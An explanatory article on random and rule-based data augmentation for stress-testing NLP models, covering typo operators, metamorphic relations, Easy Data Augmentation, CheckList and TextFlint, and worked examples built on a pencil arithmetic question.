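# Rule-based and random data augmentation for stress-testing NLP models

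## What a perturbation test is, and where rules and chance enter it

Perturbation testing checks whether a language model's answers hold up when someone alters the wording of its input in a controlled way. The tester takes questions or texts with known answers, makes altered copies, runs the model on both, and compares the results. The method is part of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, but much of its vocabulary comes from engineering, where a stress test pushes a system past its normal working range to find weak points. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) applied that idea to judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The system that scored highest on ordinary sentence pairs got 74% of them right, but it got only 21% right on pairs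 that required comparing quantities, where guessing would have got 33%.

### One question and four altered copies

The four examples below alter the first sentence of this arithmetic question: "Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer to the original question is 30.

| Alteration | First sentence afterwards | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a random letter with another random letter | Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 penqils and gives away 6. | 30 |
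| Replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencild and gives away 6. | 30 |
| Change the number of pencils in a box and recompute | Mia buys 3 boxes of 15 pencils and gives away 6. | 39 |
| Delete a random word | Mia buys 3 boxes of pencils and gives away 6. | none |

The original question with its answer is the *item*. Each altered copy is a *variant*, and the procedure that turns an item into a variant is an *operator*. The operator behind "penqils" is a *random perturbation* because it chooses the edit at random, without regard to language or how people write. The keyboard and number operators are *rule-based perturbations* because their edits follow a stated rule. The *edit rate* is the share of the item's words that the operator alters, which is one in eighteen for all four variants.

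A test also needs an *expected behaviour*, which is what a correct model should do with the variant. It should keep its answer for the two misspellings and change it to 39 for the changed number. A model that still answers 30 has probably matched the question to something familiar without doing the sum. A *flip* is a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between item and variant.

The deletion has no sensible expected behaviour because nobody can work out the answer without the number in a box. If the tester keeps the old answer, a model would lose a mark for pointing out the missing number and gain one for guessing 30. The variant lacks *validity*, which requires that the stated answer still be correct and that a reader can still work it out from the text. The same operator could have deleted "does" from the second sentence and produced a valid variant, so testers have to check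 each variant, for instance with human annotators.

Two more properties describe the set of variants as a whole. *Realism* is how closely they resemble what users write, in kind and in frequency. A typist aiming for "s" can hit the neighbouring "d", but one aiming for "q" is unlikely to hit "c". If users mistype one word in fifty, a test that misspells every other word is unrealistic even if each typo is plausible. *Coverage* is how much of a defined space of alterations the variants sample. The pencil question contains 62 letters, each of which could be replaced by any of 25 others, so there are 1,550 possible single-letter replacements. A letter on an English keyboard touches at most six others, so the neighbouring-key rule is more realistic but can produce no more than about a quarter of these replacements.

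### Testing without knowing the answer

The number-changing rule gives the correct answer for each new input it creates. For most new inputs, the correct answer isn't readily available, a problem software testers faced long before language models existed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a *test oracle* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting such a procedure. A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but without an automatic oracle, a person has to check every output.

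Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round this. Their clearest example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is impractical on a large network, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can run the program in both directions without knowing the true distance, and if the two results differ, at least one is wrong.

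The required connection between the two outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the model, R_i is a relation between the inputs and R_o is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. If x₂ is x₁ with one mistyped letter, the output relation is f(x₂) = f(x₁). If x₂ puts 15 pencils in each of the three boxes instead of 12, the output relation is f(x₂) = f(x₁) + 9, which a tester can check without solving either problem. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describe four steps: pick source inputs, transform them into follow-up inputs, run the system on both, and check the relation. Source and follow-up correspond to item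 and variant, except that the source needs no known answer. One relation can therefore serve as the oracle for any number of tests, which *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes as the method's main economic advantage.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. A metamorphic relation is not sound, because a model can make the same error on the original and the variant and still pass. It is complete only if the variants are valid, since an invalid variant makes a correct model look faulty.

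Cho and colleagues measured how much both gaps matter. They ran 561,267 tests on three models, using 36 relations and four language tasks. They chose datasets with known answers so that they could compare the two kinds of check. The relation failed in 18% of the tests. In about 27% it held although the model's answer to the original input was wrong. In about 11% it failed although that answer was right, a fault that an ordinary test on the original alone would miss. They inspected 967 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of the false alarms was a bad transformation, as when a misspelling operator turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Perturbation tests that start from items with known answers avoid the first gap, because they can compare the variant's answer with the correct one as well as with the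 model's earlier reply, but they are just as exposed to bad transformations.

*Random testing*, by contrast, concerns where inputs come from. A program draws them independently from some distribution, and the tester still needs an oracle to judge the outputs. The distribution determines what the result means. Drawing evenly from all possible inputs gives broad coverage, whereas drawing them in the proportions that users produce is more realistic and lets the tester estimate how often users will meet a failure. That estimate takes many tests. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, the probability that 459 independent draws all pass is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%, so a tester needs 459 passes without a failure to be 99% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Testing 459 typos in the pencil question would not support that conclusion, because the results would give very little evidence about other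 questions.

The two methods combine easily and have been combined from the start. Chen and colleagues noted that the first inputs could be selected at random. In one of their examples, a program searches a huge sorted list and reports that an entry is missing. Scanning the whole list to confirm this would take too long, so the tester picks an entry at random and asks the program to find it. Under the rule, the right answer is the position the entry came from.

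### The four choices inside an operator

An operator that edits words must choose which word to alter, where in the word to edit, what kind of edit to make, and what to insert. Its designer can fix each choice by rule or leave it to chance, and the random options need not be equally likely.

MulTypo, a typo generator that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built for twelve languages, shows how finely the two can mix. The user sets a typo rate; at 10%, the eighteen words of the pencil question would get two typos. A rule first protects numbers, written as digits or as words, so that a slip cannot change the sum. The program then draws a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length:

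P(w) = √|w| / Σ√|w|

With the three numbers left out, each "pencils" has about an 8.8% chance of being chosen and "of" about 4.7%, compared with 6.7% if all words were equally likely. The weighting reflects older findings that longer words attract more typos. Next the program draws a position, favouring later letters, and one of four edits: replacement, insertion, deletion, or a swap of two adjacent letters. A replacement must come from a neighbouring key, and a swap may only involve letters that a trained typist types with different hands. After each typo, the program halves the word's weight to spread typos across more words.

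Other operators combine rules and chance differently. The spelling test of Naik and colleagues picks a word at random and uses the rule about neighbouring keys to make the replacement. Their number test picks a quantity in a sentence at random, changes it, and puts "less than" in front if the new number is higher or "more than" if it is lower. "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" becomes "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement", which follows from the original. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) calculated which words mattered most to a model's prediction and put the typos there, so that "a young swan" became "a youneg s5wan".

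| Operator | Which word | Which position | Which edit | What goes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random replacement | chance, evenly | chance | fixed: replace | any letter, by chance |
| 2018 spelling test | chance | chance | swap, or replace | neighbouring key |
| MulTypo | chance, favouring long words; never numbers | chance, favouring later letters | one of four, by chance | for replacements, a neighbouring key |
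| Typos on important words | ranked by importance to a model | chance | fixed: insert | any letter or digit, by chance |
| 2018 number test | chance, among the quantities | the whole number | fixed: change | another number, with a phrase set by rule |

Almost no operator in current use is entirely rule-based or entirely random, so readers learn little from the word "random" in a paper's description of its typos. The "naive" baseline that Zhao and colleagues compared with MulTypo makes the same four kinds of edit and drops only the keyboard constraints. Operators that use a large language model (LLM) combine rules and chance differently. Cho and colleagues used ordinary code for simple edits and prompted an LLM for harder ones such as paraphrases. The instruction in the prompt is a rule, but the LLM samples its wording, and theirs did not let them set a random seed, the starting number that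 makes a program repeat the same draws.

The expected behaviour cannot be set by chance. An operator that edits text at random cannot work out a new answer, so its designer has to assume that the original answer still holds. If the answer is supposed to change, the test needs a rule for how it changes.

### Training, testing and searching for failures

The same edits serve three purposes, and a good operator for one can be a poor one for another.

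Developers add altered copies to the training data so that a model learns to treat "pencild" and "pencils" alike, and many testing operators come from this practice. A few bad copies do limited damage among thousands of good ones, and Cho and colleagues accept that some false alarms matter less when the results feed further training. In a test, every invalid variant counts directly against the model. A tester also fixes the operators in advance and applies the same ones to every model, so the result is the rate at which each kind of edit causes a given model to fail.

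An *adversarial search* tries many edits on one model and keeps the ones that make it fail. It tests whether a harmful edit exists. A search can find a harmful typo for nearly every question even when almost all typos are harmless, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter failures. The results are also specific to the model under attack, whereas a metamorphic relation applies to any system that does the same task.

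The method of Tsuji and colleagues falls between a test and a search. It targets words the model is sensitive to, but it draws the typo only once instead of trying until the model fails. They computed word importance on the smallest of the models that shared a tokenizer and reused the result for the larger ones.

### Why a typo changes a model's input more than a reader's

A typo like "pencild" is one wrong letter to a person, but language models usually don't receive letters. A *tokenizer* cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. The model looks up a list of values for each number and computes from those. Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer strings break into pieces. In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is a single token but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", so one extra letter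 replaces the right token with two unrelated ones. They tested the effect of typos on questions that asked for a word from its definition, using only questions each model had answered correctly. One typo in the most important word cut accuracy from 100% to 86% for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 and to 95% for the largest.

Part of the harm may come from splitting words into several tokens. According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated the effect by giving models byte-identical text split into different tokens from the same vocabulary. Because the text was identical, the correct answer could not change. During training, the model they followed represented the alternative splits increasingly like the standard one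 in most of its layers, but some differences remained and affected results. A different split let the model solve some problems it otherwise missed and made it fail some easy ones.

How much a given typo disturbs the input therefore depends on the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on questions with realistic alterations. The model that reads text byte by byte, and so has no word pieces to break, was substantially more robust than those with standard tokenizers. They also point out that a tokenizer built from web text, where "teh" is common, is likely to have a token for "teh". A common human typo can thus reach the model as a single token that appeared often in its training data, while "penqils" will almost certainly be split into fragments.

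## Making variants by random edits

A random-edit operator needs a list of permitted edits, an edit rate and a source of random numbers. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Set the random seed.
2. Split the item into words.
3. Draw the words to edit, at the chosen edit rate.
4. For each drawn word, draw the kind of edit, its position and any new letter or word.
5. Apply the edits.
6. Record the seed and every change, so that a tester can trace a wrong answer to the edit behind it.

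nlpaug, a widely used Python library, follows this pattern when it inserts random letters. It draws the words, draws positions inside each one, and works from the last position to the first, because an inserted letter would shift any position after it. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, derived the seed from each item's identifier, which gives an item the same edits whichever model receives it.

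A program can decide separately at random whether to edit each word, or it can fix the number of edits and draw that many words. With separate choices at a rate of 0.1, the pencil question's 18 words get 1.8 edits on average, but about 15% of the copies (0.9¹⁸) are unchanged, which dilutes the measured effect. Some operators set the rate per letter. *Uniform character substitution* in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) replaces each character independently with probability p. At p = 0.1, a seven-letter word such as "pencils" stays intact only 48% of the time, compared with 90% when the rate is applied per word.

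### Edits to letters

Four edits make up most random typos. The last column counts the ways to apply each one to "pencils", using lower-case letters only.

| Edit | Example | Ways to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | pencvils | 208 |
| Delete a letter | pencis | 7 |
| Replace a letter | penqils | 175 |
| Swap two adjacent letters | pecnils | 6 |

Two programs can both make typos at random and still produce different tests. If a program chose evenly among all 396 possible edits, 97% of its typos would be insertions or replacements. If it first chose evenly among the four kinds of edit, each kind would make up a quarter of its typos.

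### Easy Data Augmentation

The best-known random edits to whole words come from Easy Data Augmentation (*EDA*; Wei and Zou, 2019), a method for enlarging training sets. For each sentence, the program picks one of four operations at random. Here is one possible result of each operation on the first sentence of the pencil question.

| Operation | First sentence afterwards | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
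| Synonym replacement | Mia buys 3 loges of 12 pencils and gives away 6. | 30 |
| Random insertion of a synonym | Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 purchase pencils and gives away 6. | 30 |
| Random swap of two words | Mia buys 3 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 12. | 6 |
| Random deletion | Mia buys boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6. | none |

The synonyms come from WordNet, a dictionary database, and the program doesn't check which sense of a word fits the sentence. It can replace "box" with "loge", a box in a theatre. It skips *stop words*, very common words such as "the" and "of", when it looks for a word with synonyms. For the first three operations, the number of edits is n = αl, where l is the sentence's length in words and α is the edit rate. Deletion removes each word with probability α. Wei and Zou recommended an α of 0.05 for training sets of up to 2,000 sentences and 0.1 for larger ones.

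With 500 training sentences, the method raised the accuracy of simple classifiers by an average of 3.0 percentage points across five tasks. With the full training sets, the gain was 0.8 points. High rates of deletion and synonym replacement hurt performance. To check that the edited copies kept their labels, Wei and Zou fed them to a classifier trained on unedited text and found that its internal representations of the copies were close to those of the originals. This is weak evidence that the labels still hold, because a classifier's representations can stay nearly the same after a change that any reader would notice.

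In *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, Wang (2022) applied the method to one of Wei and Zou's example sentences and got "homo funniness" in place of "human comedy". Wang explains that such copies still help because the sentiment of a sentence often depends on a few key words. Swaps and insertions keep those words, though deletion and synonym replacement can remove them. This reasoning doesn't apply to the pencil question, where a single swap changes the answer from 30 to 6. Wang found a similar limit when training classifiers to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Randomly edited copies lowered accuracy until the training set had roughly 50,000 original examples in Chinese, or 150,000 in English.

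*AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) inserts only punctuation marks into sentences, which keeps every word in its original order. Models trained on the resulting variants beat models trained with Easy Data Augmentation on all five datasets tested.

### The default settings of a typo operator

Papakipos and Bitton (2022), in *AugLy*, describe a library from Meta that they built with robustness testing in mind. Its edits imitate what people do to posts on social media. The typo function mixes random letter edits, slips to neighbouring keys and misspellings from a dictionary. In the documentation of AugLy, its default edit rate is 0.3, with a minimum of one word per text. It changes at most one letter per word when it imitates keyboard slips and swaps. About five words of the pencil question would change, for instance:

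"Mia buys 3 boxrs of 12 pecnils and givs away 6. How manu pencils dose she have left?"

The introductory example of AugLy uses a different setting, p = 0.5, which is the probability that a function edits the text at all, not a per-word rate.

The typo function accepts a list of words to edit first but, unlike the library's word-replacement function, has no list of words to leave alone. Swapping the digits in "12" to get "21" would change the correct answer from 30 to 57. The typo function also has no seed setting, so testers who want repeatable variants must run it through the library's wrapper for combining edits, which has one.

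### How often chance hits a word that matters

If the answer depends on k words and the program edits each word independently with probability p, it leaves all k unedited with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and edits at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the pencil question, k = 3 because the answer depends on the numbers 3, 12 and 6.

| Edit rate | One such word | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
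| 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% |
| 0.3 | 30.0% | 65.7% | 83.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 87.5% | 96.9% |

Fixing how many words the program edits changes little. If it picks exactly two of the 18 words, at least one of them is a number 31.4% of the time, and if it picks nine, 89.7% of the time.

A hit doesn't always make a variant invalid. A reader can still make out "twelev", but nobody can recover a deleted number, and changing a digit produces a different number. If every hit made the variant invalid, editing 1,000 such questions at a rate of 0.1 would produce about 271 invalid variants. A model that made no mistakes would score about 73%, and the tester would report a 27-point loss of robustness caused entirely by the operator.

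To protect those words, the tester lists numbers, number words and negations such as "not" and "never", and the program selects words to edit only from the rest, so it never selects a listed word at any edit rate.

Such a list is already a rule, because someone has to work out beforehand what the answer depends on. Hu and colleagues protected numbers, as MulTypo does. Jain and colleagues put typos only in the natural-language text of a problem. In programming tasks, that meant the plain-English description inside the code, since a typo elsewhere could break the program. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) describes a word-deletion operator that mainly removes words from a list of 508 fillers, such as "also" and "actually". The stop-word deletion operator in *perturber* (Tran, 2026) keeps question words, negations and logical words.

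A list of protected words covers only the words its designer thought of. A list of numbers and negations, for example, would miss "half", "each" and "all but". Protecting numbers also keeps mistyped numbers out of the test, although users do mistype them. Protecting words also lowers the overall edit rate, so editing a tenth of the pencil question's 15 unprotected words changes only 8% of all its words.

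### Two studies from before large language models

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo, on five tasks, including sorting questions by type and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They trained each model on clean text for each task and edited only the test data, using seven kinds of letter edit and seven kinds of word edit. For most letter edits, they picked a word at random and changed it within set rules. For example, a replacement letter came from a neighbouring key, and a deletion never removed the first or last letter.

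Inserting one letter cut RoBERTa's score on question classification from 93.1 to 79.2. Further edits added little. Averaged over all the letter edits, RoBERTa lost 17.1 points with at most one edit per question and 18.9 with up to four. ELMo, which builds its representation of a word from the letters, lost 8.8 points with one edit, while BERT lost 15.8. Repeating a word did much less harm, lowering RoBERTa's score only to 88.7.

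Moradi and Samwald took unusual care to check that their variants were valid. Three annotators reviewed those made by deletion, synonym replacement and negation, correcting the label or discarding the text where necessary, until each dataset had 200 usable variants. This took about a minute per variant. The researchers also showed 20 people edited texts alongside the originals. Participants judged that 94% of the texts with letter edits or the mildest word edits were understandable and kept their meaning. Of the texts changed by deletion, synonym replacement, negation or reordering words, only 39% still made sense with the original label, 12% needed a new label, and 49% had become meaningless. The annotators hadn't filtered the word-order variants, so RoBERTa's drop from 93.1 to 78.5 on those is probably partly due to questions that no reader could have classified.

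Many random edits fall on words that make no difference, so a tester might aim them at influential words instead. Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) compared random and aimed edits in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*. They tested FastText (a simple classifier) and a Bi-LSTM (a neural network that reads text in both directions). They used LIME to rank the words of each text by their influence on the model's prediction, then deleted one, three, five or eight words, choosing either the top-ranked words or random ones. They exempted stop words in both cases. The table gives accuracy in percent after eight deletions.

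| Dataset (average words per text) | Model | Unedited | Random words | Targeted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews (18) | FastText | 86.7 | 76.4 | 71.4 |
| | Bi-LSTM | 89.5 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| IMDB film reviews (233) | FastText | 87.3 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| | Bi-LSTM | 90.1 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| Yelp reviews (139) | FastText | 93.1 | 90.4 | 89.8 |
| | Bi-LSTM | 96.6 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| DBpedia topics (51) | FastText | 96.7 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
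| | Bi-LSTM | 99.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

Targeted deletions hurt the Bi-LSTM much more than random ones on all four datasets. They hurt FastText clearly more only on SST2, and on DBpedia the random deletions did more harm. The SST2 rows are the least informative, because an 18-word review that has lost eight content words may no longer express an opinion. Targeting also gives each model its own set of variants, so the two models' targeted scores come from different tests.

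### Random edits on large language models

Hu and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. Replacing letters at random lowered accuracy by 5.9% in relative terms, and duplicating letters lowered it by 1.4%. They attribute most of the difference to how many of the question's original tokens an edit destroys, and say that extra tokens do little harm.

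Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it dropped by 30 to 40 points when every word contained an error. Accuracy fell more when the errors were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words lowered it about twice as much as one edit in each of 50%. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to typing errors.

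In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) altered letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell by up to 10.6%. On a harder version of the exam, two small Gemma models scored slightly higher on the edited questions than on the originals. Small gains like these may be due to chance, since MMLU scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1 point across three random seeds. Larger models weren't consistently more robust, but the largest tested had only 14 billion parameters.

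At high edit rates, it is hard to tell whether a model fails because it is weak or because the question is unreadable. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) includes a MulTypo setting of 0.7 but treats it as a stress test, since typos that heavy may remove information the task requires.

Synonym replacement can damage a text even at low rates. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used nlpaug to edit students' science answers and asked Qwen 2.5-72B to grade them. Synonym replacement affected the grades more than any other edit. They examined two correct answers that the model had marked wrong after a replacement and found that the new words could change the meaning or break the grammar. Some of the measured loss therefore came from real damage to the answers.

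### What random editing does well and badly

Random editing is fast. Tran's operators that don't call a language model take a median of 24 microseconds per edit, so running the model being tested takes up nearly all of a test's time. Random editing also requires no theory of how the model might fail, and it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to look for.

Its other advantage is that the designer sets the probability of each edit. If an operator picks uniformly from the 1,550 possible single-letter replacements in the pencil question, 100 independent draws are enough to estimate the share that would make the model fail, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The estimate applies only to that operator's edits, though, and most of them are mistakes no typist would make.

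Random edits larger than a single letter mostly produce broken sentences. A word swap in the pencil question can pick any of 153 pairs of words, and only three of those pairs are two numbers. Swapping 3 and 12 leaves the answer at 30. The other two swaps produce fluent new questions with the answers 6 and 69, and a test can use them only if a rule recomputes the answer.

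## Making variants by rules

To make variants by rules, a tester decides in advance which weakness to look for and usually works in five steps:

1. Study the errors of an existing model, or list the abilities that the task requires.
2. For each error or ability, write a rule that alters an item or builds a new one.
3. State the expected behaviour.
4. Run the rule over many texts.
5. Have people check a sample of the results.

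Some rules imitate typos or the grammar of second-language writers, but most test understanding, such as whether a model can handle negation or compare two numbers.

### Stress tests built from a model's errors

Naik and colleagues based their tests on a model's errors in natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. If the premise is "Mia bought three boxes of pencils", the hypothesis "Mia bought pencils" follows from it (*entailment*), "Mia bought nothing" conflicts with it (*contradiction*), and "Mia is a teacher" does neither (*neutral*). They sorted 100 errors made by the best single model on MultiNLI, a large collection of such pairs, by likely cause and wrote tests for six of the causes. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy among six models, which scored between 64% and 74% on unaltered pairs.

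| Cause | Share of errors | What the rule does | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 29% | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | unchanged | 47–58% |
| Negation words | 13% | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | unchanged | 40–52% |
| Antonyms | 5% | Replaces a noun or adjective with its opposite | contradiction | 6–36% |
| Numbers | 4% | Changes a quantity or puts "more than" or "less than" in front | set by the rule | 21–31% |
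| Unequal length | 3% | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | unchanged | 48–64% |
| Spelling and grammar | 3% | Makes one typo in the hypothesis | unchanged | 51–68% |

The antonym and number rules make *competence tests*, which require a particular kind of reasoning. For antonyms, a program guesses the sense of each noun and adjective in a sentence, looks up an opposite in WordNet, and pairs the original sentence with the altered one. For numbers, the researchers took 2,500 sentences from a collection of algebra problems, because few sentences in MultiNLI contain quantities. Each sentence yields an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral pair. If the sentence says that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, the entailed hypothesis could be that he has less than 750 pounds. The contradictory hypothesis either changes the number or puts "more than" or "less than" before the original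 one. The neutral pair swaps the premise and hypothesis of the entailed pair, because knowing that Tim has less than 750 pounds doesn't settle whether he has 350.

The three rules that add a phrase make *distraction tests*, and their validity rests on a small piece of logic. A statement that is true in every possible world can join either sentence without changing how the two relate:

(p ⇒ h) ⟹ (p ∧ True ⇒ h)

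The typo rule makes a *noise test*.

Three annotators checked samples of the results, and at least two of them agreed with the label the rule assigned on 91% of the number pairs and 86% of the antonym pairs. Replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always create a contradiction. For example, swapping "yes" for "no" at the end of a chatty sentence may not change its meaning. Faulty labels could lower a perfect model's antonym score by about 14 points, but the best model scored only 36%.

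The errors showed that the models relied on a shortcut, treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. An antonym pair differs in a single word, and on average 86% of the wrong answers to these pairs were "entailment". Adding "and true is true" pushed most models towards "neutral", because the hypothesis then contained words that the premise lacked.

In the negation test, the researchers expected the word "not" to push models towards "contradiction", but that error didn't become more common. Models again chose "neutral" too often, apparently because of the extra words. A rule's name describes only the suspected cause of failure, so somebody has to inspect the wrong answers to confirm it.

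The results also depended on which model's errors inspired the tests. That model scored lowest of the six on shared words, negation, numbers and spelling. The six might have ranked differently on tests based on another model's errors.

### Templates and CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, start from a list of abilities. Their method, CheckList, is a grid with a row for each ability, such as vocabulary, names, negation, the order of events or logic, and a column for each of three types of test:

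- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple new questions with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An *invariance test* alters a text in a way that should leave the model's answer alone, such as changing the city named in a complaint about an airline.
- A *directional test* alters a text in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

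Invariance and directional tests check metamorphic relations, so they work on texts without known answers. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled tweets to airlines. For minimum functionality tests, which have no original item to alter, the tester writes a *template*, a sentence with gaps, and a program fills the gaps with every combination of words from prepared lists.

The pencil question can become a template: "{NAME} buys {A} boxes of {B} {THING} and gives away {C}. How many {THING} does she have left?"

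| Gap | Words or numbers | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| NAME | Mia, Anna, Priya, Ruth | 4 |
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| B | 10, 12, 15 | 3 |
| THING | pencils, marbles, eggs | 3 |
| C | 6, 7, 8 | 3 |

The lists yield 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 questions, and the program computes each answer as A × B − C. All four names are women's names, so "she" always fits, and nobody gives away more than she has in any of the questions. The same template also works for the other types of test. Replacing Mia with Ruth should not change the answer, and raising C from 6 to 7 should lower it by one.

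The 324 questions all have the same sentence structure and contain only 27 different sums. A model that misread "gives away" would probably fail nearly every one, so results on these questions provide much less information than results on 324 questions from different writers.

Thinking of words for the gaps takes effort, so CheckList includes a language model that suggests them. Given "I really ___ the flight", it offers verbs such as "enjoyed" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists.

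Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table shows failure rates in percent for five of the tests.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two adjacent letters | invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
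| Change a place name | invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

These percentages measure different things. A model fails an invariance case when its prediction changes noticeably, whether or not it was right before, and fails a minimum functionality case when it gives a wrong answer. But the gap between a few percent for random typos and nearly 100% for a negation at the end of a sentence is too large for that difference to explain. The problem did not show up in ordinary test scores, where BERT was right on 91.5% of the standard film-review sentences that contained a negation.

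Templates also let a tester change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT model that answers questions about a passage. Given sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is." and asked who was a doctor, it wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor instead, it erred only 3.2% of the time.

"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" reports a study of whether the CheckList method helps people find faults. Eighteen people with some NLP experience had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. A third worked unaided, a third received a list of language abilities to test, and a third received the list and tools for writing test cases from templates.

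| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one fault per person, well within the variation among six people. The participants rated how serious the faults they found were, but a new person's separate ratings gave nearly the same totals.

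Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the service in the table. The team thought of roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help. They found many faults they hadn't known about, in a product that paying customers had used for years.

### A formal definition of a rule

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, define a *linguistic rule* as a function R that takes a text s and a task T and returns a set of new texts S′. Each new text must still be a proper example of the task, one that an ideal solver would answer and not reject. A risotto recipe, for instance, is not a legitimate variant of a film review. The correct answer may change. A model is robust to the rule, within a tolerance τ, if

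E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where p is its performance on the task and p′ its performance on the new texts. This is a stricter demand than invariance, since a model can't pass by repeating an earlier mistake.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote templates for negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm, and tested four kinds of small neural network on them. All four scored about 90% on ordinary film reviews and between 40% and 56% on the templates. Some researchers train models to keep their answer when any word is replaced by one with a similar meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained two of their networks this way, but this generally didn't help on the templates. Robustness to swapped words is thus different from robustness to rules of language, and a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

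### Libraries of ready-made rules

Writing rules from scratch for every project is slow, so researchers have collected them in libraries. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a library for English and Chinese with 20 general transformations and 60 task-specific ones, covering 12 tasks.

A transformation can suit one task and not another, depending on what determines the correct answer. One TextFlint rule turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new sentence is nonsense, but the replacement is still a noun, so the rule works for part-of-speech tagging, where a model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The same rule would make a reading comprehension test invalid. Another rule is only for *aspect-based sentiment analysis*, which asks for the writer's opinion of one particular thing. It turns "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries"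 into "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", which changes the correct answer for the burgers but not for the fries.

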